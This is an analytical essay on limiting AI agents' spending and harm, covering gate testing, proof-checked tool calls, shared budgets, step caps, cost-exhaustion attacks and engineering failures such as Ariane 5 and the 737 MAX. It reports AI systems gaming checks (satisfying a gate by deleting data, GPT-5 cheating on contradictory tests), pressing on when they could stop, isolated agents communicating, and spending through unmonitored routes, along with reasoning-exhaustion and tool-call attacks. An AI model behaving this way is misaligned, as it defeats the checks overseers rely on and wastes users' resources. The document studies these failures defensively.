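Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a run never reports success unless every gate has accepted its node's result. The proof doesn't cover whether the gates are right to accept. They tested that by damaging finished work from their own catalogue of 69 loops in various ways and checking whether the gates rejected it.

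Forty-seven defects were found in gates that had already passed review. One gate for a set of accounts checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category, so a worker could satisfy it by deleting all the transactions.

After the researchers repaired the gates, none of 209 damaged results got through. They then tested the same gates on work damaged in a new way, with its structure kept but its content removed. One result was a data-processing agreement with all the right headings and no text under them. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such results (23.3 per cent), so the earlier score of zero showed only that they caught the kinds of damage already tested.

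A larger attempt budget gives a faulty gate more chances to accept a bad result, and a single wrong acceptance ends the loop. If a gate wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad results, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of four bad attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 18.5 per cent.

The researchers also count six cases in which they had declared a limit that nothing enforced. In one, the harness checked the time limit only between attempts, so a loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default timeout stopped it. In another, the rule for stopping stalled workers could not take effect for some agents, because the harness compared the files with a copy from the start of the run. A change in the first attempt therefore made every later attempt look productive. In a third, the time proof requires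 the reserve to be less than half of W, but the code allowed exactly half.

Because the time limit was not enforced, nobody had noticed that it was too short in 65 of the 69 loops. Those loops allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, although a typical turn by a real agent took about 48 seconds. The tests had not revealed this because their demonstration worker needed only 0.4 seconds per attempt. The researchers now allow 90 seconds per attempt plus the reserve. For every declared limit, they recommend asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

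### A proof with every tool call

A harness can count attempts and seconds without any information about what the agent is doing. Other limits depend on the effects of each action. For example, whether a booking fits a travel budget depends on its fees and on payments that haven't yet gone through.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to prove that each tool call is safe before the call can run. The people involved first agree on a formal contract, which states the conditions that must always hold and describes everything each tool might do. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove for each call, checks the agent's proof, and makes the call only if the proof is correct.

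The proof must cover every situation consistent with what the agent can see, everything the tool might do during the call, and any changes that may occur while the agent is preparing the proof. It must also show that the tool's description allows at least one outcome. Otherwise, the agent could "prove" that a call is safe when the description doesn't cover it, because a description that allows no outcomes allows no unsafe ones.

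Suppose a family gives an agent €2,000 to book three hotel nights. The agent can book the first night for €900 and the other two for €500 each, proving each time that the total stays within the budget. A fixed limit of €600 a night would also protect the budget but would reject the first booking. Finding a proof can be hard, but the Airlock only has to check it, which is usually much easier.

The Airlock also has to write the statement to be proved. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents cheated a system based on Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, by changing the notation, which could turn a difficult statement into a trivially true one.

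For a simple budget B, the agent only has to prove that b + q ≤ B, where b is the total already committed and q is the most the new payment can cost. Ordinary code can check this inequality just as reliably. Proofs are more useful for conditions that no fixed rule can decide without rejecting some safe actions.

To make sure that b covers the money actually charged, the Airlock records each payment's maximum before it asks the payment provider to authorise that amount. For every payment,

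amount charged ≤ amount authorised ≤ amount recorded

Adding up all the payments shows that the total charged is at most b, and therefore at most B. The Airlock never removes or lowers an entry, because charges can arrive late. If it repeats a request, it uses the same identifier so that the provider doesn't treat the repeat as a second payment. The guarantee depends on the provider never charging more than the authorised amount, including fees.

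#### Reserving enough to stop

Some costs keep rising even if the agent does nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues consider an agent that runs jobs on rented cloud computers. A controller in the Airlock has to shut the jobs down before their cost exceeds the budget.

Let b be the bill so far, k the highest rate at which it can grow, and h the longest time a shutdown can take. The controller must maintain

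b + kh ≤ B

After u minutes of shutdown, the bill is at most b + ku and the remaining shutdown time is at most h − u. The bill plus the money still needed to finish is therefore at most

(b + ku) + k(h − u) = b + kh ≤ B

The condition is an invariant, and when the shutdown ends the bill is still within the budget.

If an agent spends $60 a minute and takes three minutes to stop, shutting it down can cost $180. With a budget of $1,000, the controller must therefore start the shutdown by the time the bill reaches $820, just as a car must start braking while it still has room to stop before an obstacle.

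A controller that checks the bill only at intervals has to start earlier. If p is the longest time until it can next act, it may wait only if

b + k(p + h) ≤ B

With checks once a minute, the controller can wait if the bill is at most $760. At $761 it has to start the shutdown at once, because the bill could reach $821 before the next check. Any delay in starting the next check counts towards p.

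The same condition applies when the agent asks to start more jobs. Suppose the bill is $750 and the new jobs would raise the rate to $100 a minute. A three-minute shutdown could then cost $300 and bring the bill to $1,050, so the Airlock must refuse, even if starting the jobs is free.

If stopping really takes five minutes, a shutdown that starts at $820 can end at $1,120. The controller also needs the current bill. If the provider's figures are ten minutes old, the company may already owe $600 more than they show, and b has to include that amount.

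#### What the proof assumes

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes. This result needs four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only correct proofs.
- The description of each tool includes everything that can happen while the tool runs, including changes with other causes.
- The contract starts in a state that satisfies its conditions, and the Airlock's controller preserves them between the agent's calls.
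- The Airlock runs one operation at a time and makes exactly the call that the agent proved safe.

To conclude that the people involved are protected in the real world, two more are necessary:

- The Airlock's records correctly describe the world.
- The contract's conditions are enough to prevent the harm that the parties want to avoid.

The last assumption lets the same argument apply to every agent, including a malicious one:

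- The agent can affect the system only through the Airlock.

An agent can spend money without supplying any proof if it finds a company credit card number in a file and can reach a shop's website directly. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore suggest running the agent in a sandbox that has no access to the Airlock's credentials and no network connection except, if necessary, to the provider of its language model.

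### Sharing a budget among agents

An agent can often start other agents to help with a task. If each received a new $100 budget, the total could grow without limit. The remedy is to take each helper's budget out of the budget of the agent that started it.

Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, prove that this rule limits the spending of the whole group. Let B<sub>A</sub> be the budget of agent A, c<sub>A</sub> the amount A spends itself, and B<sub>i</sub> the budget it gives to helper i. The rule is

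c<sub>A</sub> + Σ B<sub>i</sub> ≤ B<sub>A</sub>

We prove by induction that A and all the agents below it together spend at most B<sub>A</sub>. An agent with no helpers spends only c<sub>A</sub>, which is at most B<sub>A</sub>. Now suppose an agent's helpers all satisfy the claim. Each helper and the agents below it together spend at most B<sub>i</sub>, so the whole group spends at most c<sub>A</sub> + Σ B<sub>i</sub>, which the rule requires to be at most B<sub>A</sub>. We can repeat this step until we reach the agent at the top.

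Suppose an agent has $100. It keeps $10 and gives its two helpers $50 and $40. The first helper keeps $10 and gives $20 each to two helpers of its own. Together, the agents can spend at most $10 + ($10 + $20 + $20) + $40 = $100. To start another helper, the top agent must take the money from its own $10 or from a budget that another agent no longer needs.

Talluri and colleagues' software applies the rule to six quantities: rounds, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs between agents. It checks a planned arrangement of agents before the first model call, so it can reject an impossible plan before it uses any resources. In one of their examples, the main agent has 100 tool calls and gives all of them to its three helpers (50, 15 and 35), so it can't make any calls of its own.

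The proof assumes that every tool call has a fixed cost, but the induction only requires knowing each call's maximum cost. If the harness reserves that maximum before the call starts, every agent stays within its budget whatever the call actually costs.

#### What Agent Contracts adds

Ye and Tan use the same rule for sharing a budget but state it as a requirement, without the induction. They add a contract for each agent that covers more than resources:

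- the input the agent receives and the output it must produce
- the tools it may use
- its resource and time limits
- the criteria for success and the events that end the contract.

An agent that delegates work writes contracts for its helpers within the limits of its own contract. Every contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated, and the harness can then release any unused resources. If a helper finishes after spending $30 of its $50, the other $20 returns to a shared pool. Returning the money is safe only once the helper's last call has finished, because a call still in progress could spend the same $20 again. Ye and Tan also suggest keeping 10 to 15 per cent of the total in reserve for coordination and unexpected costs.

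The paper reports no violations of the rule in tests on 50 research topics, each with a team of three agents. But the rule only requires that the budgets assigned to the agents add up to no more than the total. One of these agents used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000. If every agent exceeded its budget by the same proportion, a team with a fully allocated budget of 100,000 tokens would use 140,000.

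In another experiment, one agent wrote code and a second reviewed it. Ye and Tan ran 70 problems with and without a contract:

| | With a contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 50,000 | none |
| Maximum rounds | 3 | 6 |
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The difference in problems solved could be due to chance, but average token use fell by 90 per cent. The token limit did not cause this saving, because none of the 70 runs reached 50,000 tokens. A single run that did would have made the variance at least 31 million, and Ye and Tan report 10.1 million. The contract also limited rounds and model calls, and the harness told the agents how much of their budget they had used. The experiment can't show how much each contributed.

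### Limits that hold only with a stated probability

If the cost of a call varies and the harness doesn't reserve the maximum, Talluri and colleagues' theorem bounds only the average spending over many runs. They also sketch a stronger result, which uses the *Azuma–Hoeffding inequality* to show that a large overrun is unlikely.

Suppose a task makes n calls, each costing between 0 and m. Suppose also that the expected cost of the next call is never more than μ, whatever has happened so far. The inequality then gives

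probability that the total is at least nμ + x ≤ e<sup>−2x²/(nm²)</sup>

If each of 1,000 calls costs at most $1 and has an expected cost of at most 5 cents, the expected total is at most $50. The chance that the total reaches $134 is less than one in a million. A limit guaranteed to hold on every possible run would have to be $1,000.

As with the adaptive shields, the small chance of failure adds up over many runs. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a day could see an overrun as often as once every 100 days.

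The figure also depends on the assumed expected cost. If a web page leads an agent to write much longer answers, the expected cost of a call might rise to 50 cents. The expected total would then be $500, and overruns would be normal. Data from earlier tasks can't rule this out, because the page may be new or an attacker may have written it.

An engineer can still use the probability to choose a budget. If the harness sets the limit at $134 and reserves $1 before each call, no task can spend more than $134, even if the estimate of 5 cents is wrong. An error in the estimate then causes more tasks to run out of money before they finish.

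## What can an AI agent still do inside its budget?

A harness can guarantee that an agent never spends more than $134, but the agent can delete a database or move a company's savings with a call that costs one cent. A budget limits harm only if there is also a limit on how much harm the agent can do with each cent it spends.

The calculation is like the one that turned a gas limit into a time limit. Suppose action i costs at least c<sub>i</sub> and does at most D<sub>i</sub> of damage. With a budget of B,

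total damage ≤ B × max(D<sub>i</sub>/c<sub>i</sub>)

If an agent can only send emails, and each unwanted email costs 1 cent and does at most 5 cents of harm, a $10 budget limits it to 1,000 emails and $50 of harm. If the agent can also delete a database worth $1 million with a one-cent call, the same calculation gives a limit of $1 billion, and cutting the budget to $1 only lowers that to $100 million. Only a budget of less than a cent would protect the database, and with that the agent couldn't do anything.

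Budgets work against harm that takes many steps or a lot of computation, such as sending spam. For harm that takes one step, the operator has to restrict what the agent may do. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an agent's ability to delete a database doesn't mean it has the authority to do so for every goal. Foster adds that existing software has no standard way to express authority that depends on the goal.

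### The chance of harm at each step

Some agents need dangerous permissions to do their job. A maintenance agent may have to delete old records, so its operator can't rule out a wrong deletion and can only try to make one unlikely.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats a run as a competition between different endings. At each step, the agent may

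- finish the task, with probability s
- stop safely, for example by asking a person for help, with probability g
- cause an effect outside what the operator allowed, with probability e.

Otherwise it goes on to the next step. A monitor that can end the run adds a fourth possibility. The *total hazard*, h, is the total probability that the run ends at a given step. Bouke's third ending includes reversible effects, but here it means only irreversible harm.

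If the hazards are the same at every step, the chance that a run reaches step t is (1 − h)<sup>t−1</sup>, and the chance that it ends in harm at exactly that step is e(1 − h)<sup>t−1</sup>. Adding these up over a budget of K steps gives

probability of harm = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)<sup>K</sup>]

To keep this at or below a tolerance ε, the operator needs

K ≤ ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h)

Suppose the total hazard h is 0.01, the hazard of harm e is 0.001 and the operator tolerates a chance of harm ε of 5 per cent. Then εh/e is 0.5, and K can be at most ln 0.5/ln 0.99 ≈ 68.97, so the largest budget is 68 steps.

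Without a cap, the part in square brackets approaches 1 and the probability approaches e/h, which is 10 per cent here. An operator who tolerates 10 per cent or more doesn't need a finite cap, because enough runs end in some other way first.

Agents with the same ratio e/h can reach harm at different speeds. If finishing and harm are the only endings and are equally likely, half of all uncapped runs end in harm. The probability of harm within ten steps is about 9 per cent if each ending has a hazard of 0.01 per step, and about 45 per cent if each has a hazard of 0.1.

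### What the cap costs

Suppose the total hazard of 0.01 consists of 0.008 for finishing, 0.001 for stopping safely and 0.001 for harm. The table shows roughly what happens to 1,000 runs. In the last column, tighter permissions block half of the harmful actions, which raises the largest budget from 68 steps to 313.

| Ending | No cap | 68 steps | 313 steps, tighter permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
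| Finishes the task | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Stops safely | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Causes harm | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Runs out of steps | 0 | 500 | 50 |

The 68-step cap halves both the number of harmful runs and the number of finished tasks. The ratio stays at one harmful run for every eight finished tasks, because a cap reduces the probability of every ending by the same factor. If the operator restarts the 500 unfinished runs until they end, the number of harmful runs goes back up to 100.

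Tighter permissions work better because they change the hazard itself. Bouke writes e as a × b, where a is the chance that the agent attempts a prohibited action and b is the chance that the attempt takes effect. In one study Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs but carried them out in only 41 per cent.

A step cap is much more useful when the task is impossible, because there is no work to lose. With s at zero and the other hazards unchanged, half of uncapped runs end in harm. A 68-step cap reduces that to 6.4 per cent, which is still over the 5 per cent tolerance. To meet the tolerance, the operator would need a cap of 52 steps. If the agent also has no way to stop and nothing monitors it, an uncapped run is certain to end in harm eventually.

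Bouke reviewed 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026. In six, the agent couldn't complete the task within its permitted limits. In 13, according to the reports, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. When researchers gave GPT-5 programming tasks with contradictory tests, letting it refer a task to a person cut its rate of cheating from 54 to 9 per cent.

The harness also has to act on the agent's decision to stop. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but a configuration error prevented the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times.

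### Why 68 steps is not a guarantee

Bouke calls the formula a bound conditional on the model, "not a guarantee", mainly because the hazards may depend on the budget. An agent told it has few steps left might skip a backup or a test. If the 68-step cap made each step twice as likely to cause harm, the probability of harm would be 9.6 per cent, almost the same as with no cap.

No one has good measurements of the hazards either. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found none that published everything needed to estimate the hazards. Seventy-nine didn't separate running out of budget from failing the task, and 90 didn't state whether the agent knew its budget. The values 0.01 and 0.001 above are only illustrations. Even with the right values, the harm could come at the first step.

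The probability of harm also grows with the number of agents. If 20 agents take up to 68 steps each and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 64 per cent. If the runs aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 5 to 99 per cent. To keep the whole group within 5 per cent without assuming independence, the operator would have to limit each agent to a 0.25 per cent chance of harm, which allows only two steps per agent.

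Even this assumes that the agents don't change each other's hazards. Bouke cites an August 2026 investigation in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other.

### How a fixed limit loosens

The safety of many limits depends partly on what the model can't do. A budget of 500 calls may seem safe because today's agent would run out before completing a fraud that takes an expert several weeks, but a later model might complete it within the same budget.

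METR tracks this kind of progress with the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put it at about 50 minutes for the best model in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate equivalent to tenfold growth in a year.

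We can estimate how long a safety margin lasts. If a harmful task is r times too long for today's models and the horizon doubles every τ months, models will reach it after

τ × log<sub>2</sub> r months

If the trend continued, a task that takes an expert 270 hours, ten times the present horizon, would come within reach in about a year. A 2,700-hour task would come within reach in about two, so making the margin ten times larger would gain only about one more year.

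The same formula applies to falling prices. Suppose a harmful task costs $400 in model calls and the agent's budget is $50. If the cost of the task halves every six months, the task fits within the budget after 18 months, even though the budget is still $50. If the limit is set in tokens, a lower price per token doesn't let the agent do more, but a new model that needs fewer tokens for the same work does.

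It is uncertain how soon all this will happen, because the horizon does not measure work per dollar or per call, and researchers disagree about how well it reflects real jobs. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because systematic errors in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the dates above by about four months.

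Naam (2026) raises a larger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares estimates based on METR's data with figures for work inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the horizon for real work doubled at METR's rate, a 33-fold gap would delay the dates by about 18 months. Naam argues that the horizon for real work is growing more slowly, so the delay could be longer.

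The kind of task may explain part of the gap. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models do much better at work with a checkable answer than at work that requires judgement. This gives an operator only limited reassurance, because some harmful tasks also have results that are easy to check, such as whether stolen money has arrived. An operator who gives an agent a new model should therefore treat the old limit as untested.

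### When running out of budget causes harm

An agent replacing a shop's payment system might switch off the old system and then run out of money before it switches on the new one. Its spending stays within the limit, but customers can't pay until somebody notices the problem and fixes it.

Foster argues that killing an agent once it exceeds its limit can be too late, because it may already have run up costs or done something irreversible. Killing it can also throw away its plans and everything it has learned about the task. Foster would prefer agents to simplify the work or ask for more resources as the budget runs low.

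The harness can prevent the failure at the shop by keeping a reserve, like the one for shutting down cloud jobs. Here the reserve must be large enough to finish the change or reverse it.

#### Attacks that use up the allowance

Attackers can deliberately use up an agent's budget. *OverThink* (2025) describes attacks that make a model produce far more reasoning than a question needs. The attacks aren't meant to produce a harmful answer, so defences that look for harmful output may not detect them. The method works on agents as well as on models used alone.

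The malicious prompts in *ReasoningBomb* (2026) comply with content policies and stay within limits on the number of requests. They are a particular problem for subscription services, where the user pays a fixed fee and the provider pays for the extra computing.

Attackers can also raise costs through tool calls. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) reports on a study in which attackers drew agents into long chains of tool calls. The cost of a query rose by up to 658 times, yet the agent completed the task, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. Limiting the length of each reply wouldn't prevent this.

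When customers share a budget, an attacker who runs up costs can also cut off service to everyone else. Suppose an ordinary query costs 1 cent and a company allows $100 a day, enough for 10,000 queries. At 658 times the cost, 15 malicious queries use up nearly the whole allowance, and the other customers get no answers for the rest of the day. With a separate limit of 10 cents per query, the attacker would need 1,000 queries. But an honest customer whose question needs 20 cents of work would also get no answer.

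According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the most direct defence against excessive reasoning is a budget that the system enforces by construction. Other defences train or instruct the model to be brief. In one study, asking for concise reasoning shortened responses by about 48 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy outside mathematics. Another method, which adjusts the model itself, shortened the reasoning on a set of school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225 with very little loss of accuracy. These methods save money in ordinary use, but they don't guarantee a maximum length against an attacker who adapts to them.

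### Accidents, scale and review

The strongest practical case for budgets comes from accidents. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays an example from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company had given an agent access to its billing databases to reconcile accounts. The agent came across a corrupted record, its formatting tool failed, and it kept trying to correct the problem. In less than an hour, and without any attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 API calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

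The calls cost about $3.33 each on average, so a $500 limit would have stopped the agent after about 150 of them, or within a minute at the average rate. That would have saved 99 per cent of the money, but the agent might still have disrupted the transactions, because it could write to the databases and one early mistake may have been enough.

However, a budget limits spending only if the agent has to stop when the money runs out. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, head of the billing company Maxio, wasted $1,000 over a weekend. According to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026), Jenkins had set the agent's account to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out.

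Budgets also limit the scale of deliberate misuse. Someone who hijacks the email agent can send 1,000 emails on its $10 budget, while a million would cost $10,000.

When an agent runs out of budget, a person can review its work before granting more. If the operator instead renews the budget automatically every 68 steps, the chance of harm climbs back towards 10 per cent. A review can keep it lower, because the longer a run lasts, the more likely it is that the task is impossible. Suppose one task in ten is impossible, with the same hazards as before. At step 68, about 16 per cent of the unfinished runs have impossible tasks. By step 300, the share is about 55 per cent, because the agent has finished most of the possible ones. A run with an impossible task has a 50 per cent chance of ending in harm if it continues, compared with 10 per cent for the others. A reviewer who can recognise these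 runs and end them therefore removes much of the remaining risk.

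## What went wrong when systems with limits failed in service?

After a serious failure, official investigators often publish what the limit was, why the designers thought it was safe and what happened instead. The five cases below involve a rocket, a missile battery, an airliner, a trading firm and a stock-market crash. In the airliner and market-crash cases, the limit held throughout but did not prevent the harm.

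### Ariane 5: a range that was safe on another rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after engine ignition. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began with a number too large for the space reserved for it in the software.

Two identical computers, one active and one on standby, measured Ariane 5's orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value always stayed well inside that range, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the value grew in proportion, a peak of 10,000 would have become 50,000.

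The standby computer failed 36.7 seconds after ignition and shut down, as its specification required after any error of this kind. The active computer failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later and sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart. A second computer protects against a random hardware fault, but it couldn't protect against this error because both computers ran the same software on the same flight.

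The engineers had analysed every operation that might cause this kind of error, found seven variables at risk and added protection for four. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. They were also trying to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, and this limit on processor time encouraged them to leave out checks.

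The routine aligned the sensors before launch and wasn't needed during the flight. On Ariane 4, it kept running for 50 seconds after the computers entered flight mode so that the ground crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature. Its computers entered flight mode 3 seconds before ignition, so the routine was due to stop about 10 seconds after it failed.

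A static proof could have caught the error, depending on its assumptions. Abstract interpretation, which can track the range of each variable through a program, would have shown that the conversion was safe for Ariane 4's velocities. That proof would still hold for Ariane 4, but it doesn't apply to Ariane 5. With no assumption about velocity, the proof would have failed, and the engineers would have had to protect the conversion or write down the range they relied on. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the computers' specification, so a proof based on that specification might also have missed the error.

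The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that testing the computers with simulated data from an Ariane 5 flight would also have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. But in the full-system tests before the launch, engineers had replaced both computers with software models. They had no chance to fix the fault once it appeared in flight, unlike NASA's engineers with Mars Pathfinder.

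### Patriot: an error that grew with running time

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery was operating nearby but did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

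When Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where it will appear next and searches only the range gate, a small area centred on that point. If an error in the prediction shifts the gate by 50 per cent or more, the system loses the Scud.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds. One-tenth has no exact binary form, just as one-third has no exact decimal form, so the computer had to cut it short. GAO's figures match a value cut off after 23 binary places:

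838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

This is about 0.0000000954 too small, so the calculated time fell behind by that many seconds with every tick. In 100 hours there are 360,000 seconds, or 3,600,000 ticks, and the total error is

3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

The next table shows how the error grew. The 20 per cent shift after 8 hours comes from Israeli data, and the later percentages assume that the shift kept growing in proportion to time.

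| Hours of running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | about 250% |

The distances correspond to a missile travelling at 2,000 m/s. Elsewhere, GAO gives the Scud's speed as about 3,750 mph (1,676 m/s), which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 m. At either speed, the shift is five times as large after 100 hours as after 20.

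The prediction depends on the time between two radar readings, so the slow clock's error would have cancelled if both times had been wrong by the same amount. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that the errors did not cancel because programmers had added a more accurate conversion to some parts of the software but not others.

Patriot's designers had expected it to defend against aircraft flying at up to 1,500 mph and to stay in one place for only a few hours. The Scud flew two and a half times as fast, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The higher speed and the longer running time each increased the shift, and their effects multiplied.

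The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software five days later, but the software didn't reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. On 21 February the Army had told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. It didn't say how long that was, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. They could have estimated the limit from the Israeli data, since a shift of 20 per cent after 8 hours means a shift of 50 per cent after 20 hours. Restarting the system would have reset the clock to zero and taken 60 to 90 seconds.

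A proof that used exact numbers would not have revealed the fault, because the formula for the prediction was correct. A proof that accounted for rounding, as VeriPhy's does, would have shown that the error grew without limit. An engineer could then have proved the prediction accurate enough only up to a stated maximum running time. Somebody would still have had to enforce that maximum by restarting the battery or building in a timer to restart it. Automatic restarts would have had to be timed carefully, because the battery can't track missiles during a restart.

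### Boeing 737 MAX: a limit on each command

The Patriot's error accumulated from millions of tiny steps. On the Boeing 737 MAX, two or three large ones were enough.

The aircraft has a movable horizontal tail surface, the stabilizer, which pilots adjust to keep the nose level without constantly pushing or pulling on the controls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, each MCAS command could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, with a limit of 0.65 degrees at high speed.

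MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. If the high reading continued, MCAS could issue another command five seconds after the pilots used their electric trim switches. A short correction therefore failed to undo the previous command and allowed a new one. The agent loops in which each repair restored the budget for more repairs had the same flaw.

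The data from Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, show how quickly the commands added up. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) gives the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, where 0 is fully nose-down:

| Seconds from first command | Cause of the movement | Change | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
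| Before | | | 4.6 |
| 0 | MCAS | −2.5 | 2.1 |
| 12 | Pilot | +0.3 | 2.4 |
| 20 | MCAS | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| 28 | Pilots | +1.9 | 2.3 |

In less than half a minute, the first three movements shifted the stabilizer 4.2 degrees towards nose-down (−2.5 + 0.3 − 2.0 = −4.2), although neither MCAS command exceeded 2.5 degrees. The crew then cut off electric power to the stabilizer, so a third MCAS command had no effect. Shortly before the crash, the electric trim was working again, and MCAS lowered the nose once more.

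On the Lion Air flight, the recorder captured at least 26 automatic nose-down commands. With a limit of 2.5 degrees per command, 26 commands could total as much as 26 × 2.5 = 65 degrees. The stabilizer can move only 17.1 degrees from one end to the other, so the limit on each command did not usefully restrict the total. Many of the commands were shorter than the maximum, and for most of the flight the captain reversed them. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. Near the end, the first officer was pulling with a force of 103 pounds, above the 75-pound maximum that certification rules allow for short periods.

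Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft back each time. Under that assumption, each command starts from the same position, so a limit on each command is enough. Boeing also rated an unwanted activation as "major", a category that did not require the detailed failure analysis reserved for more dangerous faults.

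The assumption had some basis. The day before the crash, another Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, repeatedly trimmed against MCAS, cut off the electric trim and landed safely. But they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. The pilots on the next flight faced several warnings at once, and their manuals didn't mention MCAS.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. The design reused data and assumptions from an earlier version of the aircraft, and Boeing did not consistently update the safety analyses as MCAS changed.

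Boeing could have proved that no command exceeded 2.5 degrees, and the proof would have held on both flights. To prove that the aircraft stayed controllable, Boeing would have needed an invariant, such as "the pilots can still hold the nose up with the control column". A single MCAS command might preserve this from a normal starting position, but not from every position an earlier command could have left. The engineers could have proved the invariant only by explicitly assuming that the pilots always restored the trim. A proof based on that assumption would have been correct but would not have prevented either crash.

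According to FAA (2020), Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. The new software also stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still raise the nose. This limit depends on the position the stabilizer reaches, while the old one applied to each movement regardless of where the stabilizer started.

The two crashes killed 346 people. Ethiopia's final report gives repeated MCAS commands caused by a wrong sensor reading as the probable cause of the second crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board contested parts of that report, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

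### Knight Capital: a limit that nothing enforced

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. A technician installing new code missed one of the program's eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When orders with this switch reached the missed server, they started Power Peg again.

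Power Peg originally had its own limit, a counter that added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the function when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. When Power Peg ran again, it couldn't detect that an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. It made over 4 million trades for 212 customer orders, an average of nearly 19,000 each.

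A second limit could have stopped the trading. The unexplained positions accumulated in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, the value of shares bought plus the value of shares sold short. But Knight had not connected the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall financial exposure, so the software kept trading while staff could watch the positions grow on a screen.

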